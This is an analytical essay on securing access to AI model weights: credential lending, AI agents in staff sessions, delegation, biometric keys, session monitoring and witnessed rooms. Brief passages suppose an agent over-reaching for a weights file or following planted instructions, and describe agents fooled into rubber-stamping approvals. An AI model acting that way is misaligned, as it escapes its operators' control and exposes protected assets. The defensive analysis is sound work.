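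The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, with nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Both sides have appealed. The government wants the espionage counts reinstated (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is contesting his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

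None of the 14 counts was about the badge, so the verdict does not establish that the scans happened as alleged. The main uploads had ended seven months earlier, so they did not depend on the scans. For access to weights, the more useful part of the case may be the employee who allegedly scanned the badge. Nothing in the indictment suggests that this person knew about the stolen files. To someone in that position, scanning a badge could have looked like a small favour to a senior colleague.

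### How common sharing is at work

Studies of credential sharing at work mostly concern accounts with passwords. *Normal and Easy* (Song, Faklaris and colleagues, 2019) examined how people share online accounts in the workplace and attributed many of their difficulties to software still designed for one user per account. *Account sharing sheds light on social cybersecurity* (Faklaris, 2021) ranked the most shared accounts from that research, based on 288 survey responses from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites that pay people for online tasks. People on these sites work in many different occupations and choose which surveys to answer, so the sample can show that sharing is familiar but can't show how common it is among AI engineers.

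Interviews with 23 members of workgroups at a US university gave similar results. The members described sharing as normal, easy and low-risk, and treated security as less important than their other priorities.

Hospitals are a closer comparison, because their records are sensitive and their rules explicitly forbid sharing. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (2021) reports interviews with hospital staff about how they got around a records system. Most denied sharing their login details, and the researchers never saw anyone do it, but five members of the support team acknowledged that it happened. Interviewees said people shared because they were short of time or had no computer to hand. One physician imagined a busy doctor answering a call about a patient's medicine and telling the caller to just fix it.

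The contrast between the denials and the support team's account suggests that surveys on this subject can be unreliable. People have a reason to under-report something that could get them fired, so a developer that asks its own engineers whether they lend their keys should expect under-reporting too.

*Understanding How People Share Passwords* (2024) has the most representative sample, 300 US users chosen to match the census, but it covers shared accounts in general rather than at work. Almost a third had used a personal password, or a variant of one, on a shared account, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Sharing such an account may also give away the password to something private. An engineer who uses one PIN for several devices takes a similar risk when she lends one and tells the borrower the PIN.

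None of these studies measured how often people lend hardware keys. The rate is probably lower than for passwords, since nobody can send a security key in a message and the lender has to manage without it. But letting a colleague use an open session is as easy with a hardware key as with a password, so people may share access that way instead.

The reasons people give for sharing should worry a developer more than the percentages. RAND's proposed caps would leave most of the research staff without direct access to the weights, and expiring permissions would regularly leave people without access they had the week before. If an engineer's job fails at night and the only colleague who can approve a new grant is asleep, she has the same motive as the hospital staff. Tighter rules could therefore increase sharing unless the developer also makes legitimate access quick to get.

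### AI agents as users

An *AI agent* is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as editing code, running a test and starting another job when the test fails. By 2026, agents were doing much of the work in AI laboratories, often under the accounts of the staff who started them. An agent using a staff member's account is the most common of the five cases and usually the only one the employer wants.

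Suppose the engineer logs in at 9:00 by entering her PIN and touching her key, asks an agent to find out why a training run is unstable, and goes to a meeting. The agent works in her session and sends a request every two seconds. By 20:30 it has sent 20,700 requests, and she has touched her key only once. If the last request reads a file of weights, the log shows her account, her laptop and a valid login from that morning.

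The touch proves that someone with the key and the PIN was there at 9:00, but it is no evidence that that person knew about the last request, wanted it or was in the building when it was sent. The inactivity limit that NIST recommends for AAL3 sessions works for people, who stop typing when they leave their desks, but an agent that keeps sending requests may keep the session active up to the 12-hour limit.

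That last request could have had three causes. The engineer may have asked for the file. The agent may have wrongly decided that it needed the file to finish the task. Or an outsider may have planted instructions in a document, which the agent read and followed. If the log contains only her name, an investigator cannot tell whether the cause was a dishonest employee, a faulty agent or an outside attack.

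A developer can let a software agent act for a person in two ways. Under *impersonation*, the agent uses the person's session, and the server treats the agent's requests as hers. Under *delegation*, the agent has its own account and credential, and is identified to the server as acting on her behalf. A *delegation record* lists who gave the agent its task, what the task was, what access came with it and when that access ends.

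Delegation lets the developer give an agent less access than the engineer has. If *P* stands for a set of permissions, the agent may do only what lies in all three of

*P*(engineer) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(task).

For instance, the engineer may be allowed to run jobs on three models and request copies of their weights. The developer forbids all agents from requesting copies, and the current task concerns only the first model. The agent can then only run jobs on that model. If it starts a second agent for part of the work, the server adds another set of permissions to the intersection, so an agent can never pass on more access than it received.

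| What an investigator wants to know | Agent in the engineer's session | Agent with its own identity and a delegation record |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person or a program send the request? | Often unclear | A program, if it cannot also use her session |
| Who started the program? | Presumably the engineer | The account in the record |
| Was the request within the task? | Only if someone kept her instructions | The investigator can compare it with the recorded task |
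| Can the developer stop the agent alone? | Not without ending her session too | Yes |
| Why did the agent make the request? | Unclear | Still unclear, though its instructions and the text it read may help |

The condition in the first row of the table is easy to miss. An agent may have its own account and still run on the engineer's laptop, where it may be able to use her open browser session. Its requests through that session would appear under her name, and investigators would be more confident that she had sent them herself because the agent has a separate account.

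An agent's identity also needs a credential, which can be as weak as any other service account's. A delegation record identifies the account that delegated the task, but someone other than its owner may have opened that account with a borrowed or stolen key. The record can therefore show whether an engineer or her software acted, but not whether she or a thief started the software.

They can also protect the developer against a dishonest engineer, who could tell an agent to collect weights and later call the result a malfunction. That excuse is much harder to sustain if the developer has kept the engineer's instructions where she cannot edit them.

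Agents cause a problem for rules that require two people to approve an action. If two engineers let agents handle their routine approvals, both engineers' keys may approve a request that neither has read. The calculation for multiparty authorisation assumed that an attacker has to compromise each approver independently. But the same text is likely to fool two agents that run the same model, so the second approval could add very little protection. An approval for copying weights should come from a person at the time of the request, not from a session opened earlier.

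### Whether it is enough to hold the holder accountable

One response is that it hardly matters if the user is not the holder, because the developer knows whose key was used and can hold that person responsible for everything done with it. This rule is clear and easy to apply, since the developer does not have to find out who used the key. It also places the duty to protect the key on the person best able to do so.

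For lending, the argument has some force. A holder who thinks about the consequences will refuse to lend her key if

*q* × *L* > *b*,

where *q* is the chance that the developer discovers the loan, *L* is what she would then lose and *b* is what the loan is worth to her. If she puts the chance at 2 per cent and her losses at $500,000, the expected cost is $10,000. That is far more than most favours to a colleague are worth, so accountability should prevent much casual lending, provided that people think about it this way. The hospital interviews suggest that busy people often do not. It would not prevent a loan for which somebody offered her $1 million.

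Accountability helps much less in the other cases. An engineer coerced with threats fears harm to her family far more than dismissal. An engineer whose key has been stolen made no decision that a penalty could have changed. The rule might make her more careful with the key, but it could also make her slower to report the loss, because she would have to admit that she had failed to look after it. A delay of a few hours can be enough for a thief to copy the weights.

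It seems fair to hold the engineer responsible for the task she set the agent and the access she gave it. It is less fair to hold her responsible for something she could not have foreseen the agent doing, when her employer chose the model and told her to use it. Holding her solely responsible could also leave the developer with little reason to fix the agent.

Accountability is supposed to make up for records that cannot identify the user, but a fair penalty depends on knowing what happened. A guilty holder can say that someone stole her PIN or that malware sent the commands. If the developer has only login records, it can't disprove this, and an innocent holder who says the same thing can't prove it. An employer might dismiss both holders, but a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt.

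Deterrence also weakens when the holder can leave. Someone who plans to move to a country that will not extradite her loses only a job she was about to give up anyway. An impostor working from abroad under another person's name has even less to lose, since the developer's records list someone else as the accountable person. Ding had signed an employment agreement and a code of conduct that required him to protect Google's secrets, and neither stopped him, though we can't tell from his case how many other engineers such agreements deter. Much can also depend on timing, since the FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

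Governments can sometimes penalize people and companies abroad. In October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to Ding, including his start-up, according to Associated Press. China's commerce ministry objected and said it would take "necessary measures". Sanctions may make stolen technology less profitable, but they cannot remove it from a company that has it. A state that wanted a model's weights for its own use would also have little reason to care whether a start-up could trade.

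## Ways to tie each use to the holder

Penalties come after the weights are gone, so a developer also needs checks that work while the credential is in use. Temoshok and colleagues concede that a login alone can do almost nothing against a holder who colludes with an attacker. A developer can also compare the user's biometrics with a stored record, repeat the check during the session, or require a second person in the room.

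### Fingerprint readers on security keys

Some security keys have a built-in fingerprint reader. At set-up, the key stores a *reference*, a record of the fingerprint's features. At each login, it takes a new reading and signs the server's challenge only if the reading is similar enough to the reference. Someone who borrows the key should therefore be unable to log in, unless their fingerprint is similar enough to the holder's.

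Laboratories test these readers under the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which covers authenticators in general and has four levels of certification.

| | Level 1 | Level 1+ | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test subjects for matching | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| Limit on accepting another person's finger | 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
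| Limit on rejecting the right finger | 7 per cent | 5 per cent | 7 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Limit on accepting each type of fake finger | 15 per cent | 15 per cent | 7 per cent | 7 per cent |

At levels 1 and 2, the manufacturer must also submit its own test data to support a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000. Another passage of the document instead sets the laboratory limits at 1 per cent for levels 1 and 1+ and one in 10,000 for levels 2 and 2+. The table's version is more plausible because 25 test subjects form only 300 pairs, too few to establish a rate of one in 10,000 even with no false matches.

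The false acceptance rate measures how often a reader accepts a stranger's own finger. The FIDO Alliance warns that it does not measure resistance to a dedicated attack, and the limits on accepting fake fingers are far looser. Under NIST's rules, a reader that accepts fewer than 7 per cent of fakes may allow ten failed attempts in a row before it has to slow the user down. If attempts were independent, a thief using his own finger would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting in within ten tries, and a thief with a replica that worked 7 per cent of the time would have about a 52 per cent chance. The second figure could be too high, because a poor replica may fail every time. Still, people leave fingerprints on the things they touch, and a state agency could practise on an identical key beforehand.

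If an engineer lends a colleague a security key with a fingerprint reader, the colleague can usually unlock it with a PIN she has shared. The FIDO Alliance describes authenticators that switch to a PIN after five failed fingerprint checks, and NIST requires every service that uses biometrics to offer a non-biometric alternative. The user verification flag is the same for a PIN and a fingerprint, so the server can't tell from the flag which one unlocked the key.

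The reader also cannot tell whose finger it is enrolling. If the engineer sets up her key at home, she can enrol a friend's finger beside her own, and the friend's logins will then be correct matches. The certification rules do limit the number of enrolled fingers, but only because each one gives a stranger another chance to match. If *f* is the false acceptance rate for one finger, the rate for *B* fingers is

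1 − (1 − *f*)ᴮ,

and it may not exceed one in 10,000. A reader with a rate of one in 50,000 could hold five fingers, and the calculation would be the same if they belonged to five people.

An issuer can prevent an engineer from enrolling a friend's fingerprint by supervising enrolment. The agent who registers the key can also watch the engineer place her own finger on the reader, which adds a few minutes to a visit that IAL3 already requires. The issuer must also control later changes, because if anyone with the PIN can add a fingerprint, the engineer can add her friend's after the visit. It should also stop the key from accepting the PIN in place of a fingerprint. To follow NIST's rule on alternatives, it would then have to offer another way to log in, such as a key and PIN used in front of an attendant.

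### Matching against the issuer's record

The issuer of a PIV card takes the holder's fingerprints during enrolment and stores them on the card, so the holder cannot choose whose finger it will accept. A computer can later compare a new reading with the stored record, or the card can make the comparison itself and reveal only the result, which is called *match-on-card*. Either way, a match links the user to the person the issuer enrolled, whereas a match on a self-enrolled security key links the user only to whoever set up the key.

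Both methods depend on the fingerprint reader. If the reader is on the engineer's own laptop, she could let a friend use a replica of her finger, and malware might replay an old reading. The federal card standard therefore distinguishes an unattended biometric check from an attended one, in which somebody watches the cardholder scan their finger.

A server could also compare the reading with the sample the issuer kept from proofing. Temoshok and colleagues prefer comparison on the user's own device, because an attack on a central server could affect many people at once. They require an organisation that compares readings centrally to authenticate the sensor, or the computer it is attached to, before taking a reading, and to encrypt the connection.

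Their preference for local comparison makes sense for a public service with millions of users. But a developer that has proofed 20 people at IAL3 already holds a biometric sample from each of them, so comparing centrally exposes little additional data. It also prevents engineers from controlling the references used to check them. Central comparison therefore seems better for access to weights, provided the developer owns the sensor and keeps it where nobody can tamper with it unobserved.

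A fingerprint recorded under supervision makes a credential harder to lend or steal, but an engineer can still present her finger for a friend. The check also ends at login, so somebody else can take over the keyboard afterward.

### Checks during a session

A developer can ask for the key again before each sensitive action, as RAND's level 2 requires. Someone who borrows the key then has to keep it while working, instead of returning it after logging in. If the key also requires a fingerprint that the issuer enrolled, the holder has to be present for each of these actions, so an AI agent working in the holder's session cannot complete them alone.

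Without a new check, the server has little evidence that anyone is present. Temoshok and colleagues forbid services from treating an access token, which lets an application act for a user, as a sign that the user is present. The token may remain valid long after the user has left.

If 30 people each confirm 20 actions a day and each confirmation takes ten seconds, the checks take 100 minutes of staff time a day. The larger problem may be that people avoid the checks. Temoshok and colleagues warn that constant prompts encourage workarounds, such as software that remembers the PIN and enters it automatically. The log would then show frequent, recent checks that no person had made. A developer should reserve fresh authentication for actions such as copying weights or changing who can approve a copy, and let ordinary jobs run without it.

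Location and device signals require no action from the engineer. A server can detect that her key is in use on an unfamiliar laptop, or that she seems to have logged in from two distant cities within an hour. NIST allows organisations to use these signals to reduce the risk of error but not to replace a login factor, and it requires them to assess how well the signals work and whom they might harm.

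These signals are best at detecting a thief who uses the stolen key on his own computer. They are much less useful against a colleague at the next desk or someone controlling the engineer's laptop remotely, because the device and its location are as expected. They can also flag honest staff who travel.

*Session monitoring*, also called continuous authentication, checks for signs that a different person has taken over. Software might compare the user's typing rhythm with a stored profile, or photograph the user's face every few minutes and compare it with a portrait. NIST's guidelines list typing rhythm as one characteristic a service may monitor, but they set no error limits for monitoring, so a developer would have to test a product on its own staff, including people who switch keyboards or work in poor light.

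A typing profile has the same weakness as a self-enrolled fingerprint. If the software builds a remote employee's profile from her first two weeks of work, and an impostor has been doing the job since the first day, it will record his typing as hers. It will then accept him and raise an alarm if she types. The employer could avoid this by recording the profile during a supervised visit, but this takes longer than recording a fingerprint because the software needs a reasonable sample of her typing.

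A face check can use the portrait from proofing, so it avoids that problem. But it shows only that a face is in front of the camera. The engineer could sit at her desk while someone abroad operates her laptop, and an attacker who controls the laptop could inject old video.

### False alarms from continuous checks

Suppose that 30 people work with the weights for eight hours a day and monitoring software checks each of them every five minutes. That is 96 checks per person. If the software wrongly flags the right person 1 per cent of the time, the expected number of false alarms per day is

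30 × 96 × 0.01 = 28.8,

or about one per engineer. If a security officer spends five minutes on each, the false alarms take up nearly two and a half hours of every working day.

Almost none of the alarms would be real. Suppose an intruder takes over someone's session for an hour once a year, and the software flags him in 90 per cent of its checks. He would cause about 11 alarms, compared with some 7,200 false ones over 250 working days, so about one alarm in 670 would be real. An officer who had looked into several hundred without finding an intruder would probably stop taking them seriously.

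| Rule for calling security | False calls per year | Chance of catching the intruder within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every failed check | About 7,200 | Almost certain |
| Three failed checks in a row | About 0.7 | More than 99 per cent |

Waiting for three failures would remove nearly all the false calls if errors were independent, but in practice they are not. An engineer with a bandaged hand may fail every typing check for a week, so the true number of false calls would be higher than 0.7 a year.

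Waiting also gives the intruder up to 15 minutes before anyone is called. At one gigabit per second, he could copy about 112 gigabytes in that time. RAND suggests treating a tenth of a model as a useful copy, which is 100 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model.

A developer can avoid part of this trade-off by responding in two stages. The first failed check could pause transfers of weights until the user presents an enrolled finger, and a third failure could alert security. An honest engineer would lose a few seconds about once a day. The first stage must not accept a PIN instead, because a borrower or thief may know it.

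Monitoring how the holder types doesn't help when she is acting under threat, because the software would correctly recognise her. It also works poorly for AI agents, which send requests without typing. The software either has nothing to measure or raises an alarm about a use the employer permits. If each agent had its own account, the developer could limit typing checks to people.

### A second person in the room

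In a supervised room, an attendant or colleague can see who is using the terminal. RAND's level 5 and the SL5 draft require another trusted person to be present for the most sensitive work. The developer can also install a fingerprint reader and a camera at the entrance, where they are much harder to tamper with than on a laptop at home.

The witness's evidence is independent of the key. Suppose an attendant who knows the engineer recognises her on 99 per cent of her visits and mistakes an impostor for her 1 per cent of the time. Under the rule for weighing evidence about who used a key, the attendant's recognition multiplies by 99 the odds that the engineer used it. Odds of 99 to 1 would become 9,801 to 1, whereas the valid signature would have left them unchanged.

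A good witness confirms the engineer's identity and understands her work well enough to ask why she is requesting a second copy, notice that she is reading commands from her phone, or stop a transfer before it finishes. A security guard could confirm who was in the room but might not recognise an improper command on the screen.

Witnesses can also be careless or dishonest, and a junior colleague may agree to look away as a favour, much as another employee allegedly scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing the witness at random shortly before each visit. If the engineer is one of 20 eligible people and has one accomplice among the other 19, the accomplice would be her witness about 5 per cent of the time. She could keep cancelling and rebooking visits until the accomplice was chosen, so the developer should also investigate repeated cancellations.

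A supervised room gives partial protection against coercion. Someone threatening an engineer cannot stand behind her there, and she has a chance to ask the witness for help. She may not ask if he is holding a relative, and the witness may see nothing unusual. Requiring a second person's approval would still help, because her cooperation alone would not be enough to obtain a copy of the weights.

Supervision in a room also doesn't cover software that keeps running after everybody has left. The developer could end all jobs with direct access to the weights when the session closes, though this would interrupt long experiments. If the developer can't end a job, it should have the witness check the agent's instructions and permissions before the job starts.

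Staffing a room with one attendant around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs before covering holidays and illness. Opening it for two four-hour periods a week would take eight hours. Staff who work remotely would have to travel, and urgent work might have to wait. This burden seems reasonable for copying weights, which should be rare, but probably not for every training experiment.

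### Credentials designed to prevent lending

Cryptographers have studied credential lending most closely for *anonymous credentials*, which let someone prove that she has a permission without revealing who she is. A service therefore cannot trace a lent credential back to the lender. *Credential Sharing*, a blog post by the company Pomcor, mentions an adult who sells a proof of drinking age to a minor. Engineers with access to weights are not anonymous to their employer, but methods that discourage lending of anonymous credentials could in principle also discourage these engineers from sharing access.

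Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (2001), discuss two deterrents to sharing credentials. The older one links a credential to a valuable secret from outside the system, such as the key to the user's bank account, so that sharing the credential means sharing the secret. Not everyone has a suitable secret, so they added *all-or-nothing sharing*, in which a user who lets a friend use one of her credentials once enables him to use all of them.

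The scheme uses *circular encryption*, which works roughly like a ring of locked boxes, each containing the key to the next, so anyone who can open one can open them all. In the actual scheme, the boxes contain encrypted secrets. When a user joins, a trusted authority makes sure that access to one credential will be enough to reach the rest. This requires more computation than the basic system. Setting up a pseudonym takes about 200 of the main mathematical operations, compared with about 22 for proving possession of a credential in the basic system.

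All-or-nothing sharing works by deterrence. A lender's expected loss is the chance that the borrower will abuse her credentials multiplied by the amount she would then lose. If she would lose $500,000, her expected loss is $100,000 when she lends to a stranger with a 20 per cent chance of abusing them, but $500 when she lends to a trusted colleague with a 0.1 per cent chance. The scheme is therefore weakest among close colleagues, who are probably the people most likely to ask to borrow credentials.

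Hardware keys weaken the deterrent further. The scheme relies on the lender having to hand over a secret. If an engineer lends a friend a device that never reveals its private key, he has access only until he returns it. She could also keep the device and answer his login challenges over the internet, without giving him any secret. Pomcor claims to have a sharing method that resists most of the proposed countermeasures.

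All-or-nothing sharing can also obstruct legitimate delegation. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, notes that delegating an anonymous credential in such a system requires handing over the secret key on which all the user's credentials depend. An engineer who wanted an agent to run one job would have to let it use all her credentials. Giving the agent a separate account, with a record of the delegation, is far safer.

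Other designs require the holder's body at each use. Blanton and Hudelson, in *Biometric-Based Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials* (2009), tie the credential to a value derived from the user's biometric. Her device never stores this value and has to compute it again each time:

1. At enrolment, a *fuzzy extractor* turns a biometric reading *W* into a random string *R* and some helper data *P*.
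2. The authority issues a credential that encodes a value tied to the biometric, and the device keeps the credential and *P*.
3. At each use, the device takes a new reading *W*′. If it differs from *W* by no more than a set amount *t*, the device can use *P* to correct the differences and recover *R*.
4. The user proves that she holds a valid credential tied to her biometric, without revealing either one.

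Someone who steals all the data on the device cannot use it to log in or to work out the owner's biometric. This is better than a fingerprint reader that merely unlocks a stored key, which a thief could copy with the rest of the data. A larger *t* tolerates wet fingers and imperfect scans, but correcting more errors requires helper data that protects the biometric less well.

Blanton and Hudelson's scheme still depends on the device to take a fresh reading at every use and erase it afterwards. If the engineer can alter her device to accept a saved reading, she can give a friend that reading along with the credential. The issuer has to trust the hardware with much less than in earlier biometric designs, but the scheme still needs a trusted sensor.

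*To Pass or Not to Pass* (2023) describes transferability as a major obstacle to adopting such credentials in practice. It says that biometric checks at every use may suit some purposes, such as vaccination certificates, but not all. These checks could also suit access to weights if people must use a few terminals that the developer controls, but they would suit it poorly if people can log in from any laptop.

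The same limit applies to cryptography in general. A server receives only a message, which a device computes as

response = F(*s*, *c*, *x*),

where *s* is a stored secret, *c* is the server's challenge and *x* is a reading from a sensor. Anyone with the same secret and the same reading can produce the same response. Mathematics can establish that *s* was present and that *x* matched a record, but not that *x* came from a living finger a moment ago. For that, the server has to trust the sensor or someone who watched it. Without a sensor, the developer can only make sharing unattractive.

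People could also sell or lend *personhood credentials*, which Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a way for people to show online services that they are real without revealing their identity. An issuer gives each person at most one, which limits the damage from this. Someone who wants to run 1,000 fake accounts on a service that allows one per credential has to obtain credentials from 1,000 people.

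That may be enough to protect a social network from mass manipulation, but it does much less for model weights, because an attacker may need only one borrowed credential to copy the whole file. Limiting each person to one credential would help ensure that two approvals came from two different credential holders, but one holder could still have lent a credential to the other. The credential's anonymity is also a disadvantage for a developer, which needs to know exactly whom it has admitted.

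### What these checks cost the holder

Session monitoring collects data that an employer could easily misuse. Typing records might reveal when someone takes breaks or has a hand injury, and managers might use them to judge performance. Temoshok and colleagues require a privacy risk assessment that covers how the service collects and processes these signals, and the profile it stores. A developer can also monitor only sessions that can reach the weights, compare typing on the engineer's own device and keep only the result. These measures address much of the concern for 30 people doing unusually sensitive work, but they would not justify monitoring the whole company.

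Biometrics also exclude some people. Temoshok and colleagues mention missing fingers, limited dexterity and prints worn down by chemicals or manual work. Someone who dictates commands may have no useful typing profile. FIDO's certification includes an optional test of whether readers wrongly reject people of particular ages, genders or skin tones more often than others.

If people who can't use a fingerprint reader are given a PIN instead, the exception recreates the weakness that the fingerprint was meant to remove. A login witnessed by an attendant is as secure as a fingerprint, but a disabled engineer may have to wait for someone to arrive. To spare her the wait, the developer should have an attendant available whenever her colleagues can log in by themselves. It could also offer everyone a choice of face, iris or fingerprint, since nearly all people can use at least one of them.

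The objection about coercion is harder to answer. If a stolen key no longer works without its holder, an attacker has more reason to threaten or abduct the holder. Biometrics could therefore make the weights safer but put engineers in more danger. The best response is to require more than one person to release weights, and to make that requirement public. An attacker then gains less by threatening one person, although a state might still threaten two.

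A developer could also give staff a second PIN that appears to work but silently alerts security. An attacker who knows about these PINs may demand the ordinary one, and an engineer whose family is in danger may be afraid to use the alert PIN. The alert also has to block the release of the weights without making this obvious to the attacker. If approvals are normally slow, a blocked release looks less suspicious, because the attacker would expect a delay anyway.

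Lost working time is the easiest burden to measure, and a developer can reduce it by matching the strictness of each check to the value of what the action could expose. An engineer using a restricted interface with strict output limits may need only an AAL3 login. Requesting a full copy of the weights could require a supervised room, a match to an enrolled fingerprint and a second approver.

| Control | Key and PIN lent | Key and PIN stolen | Holder coerced | Another person in the session | Software in the session |
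|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint key with PIN alternative | Little help | Little help | No help | No help | No help |
| Fingerprint key enrolled by the issuer, without PIN | Holder must be present | Strong, unless the thief has a good replica | No help | No help after login | No help after login |
| The same key used again for each sensitive action | Holder must be present each time | Strong, unless the thief has a good replica | No help | Holder must take part or be tricked | Software cannot complete the action alone |
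| Location and device signals | Helps if the borrower uses another device or place | Helps if the thief uses another device or place | Little help | Little help | Little help |
| Typing or face monitoring | Often detects the borrower after some minutes | Often detects the thief after some minutes | No help | Helps against someone at the keyboard, less against remote control | Unsuitable |
| Supervised room with a second person | Strong, unless the witness colludes | Strong, unless the witness is careless | Some help | Strong while the witness is present | Helps if jobs end with the session |
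| All-or-nothing credential | Discourages some lending | May give the thief more | No help | No help | Makes limited delegation harder |
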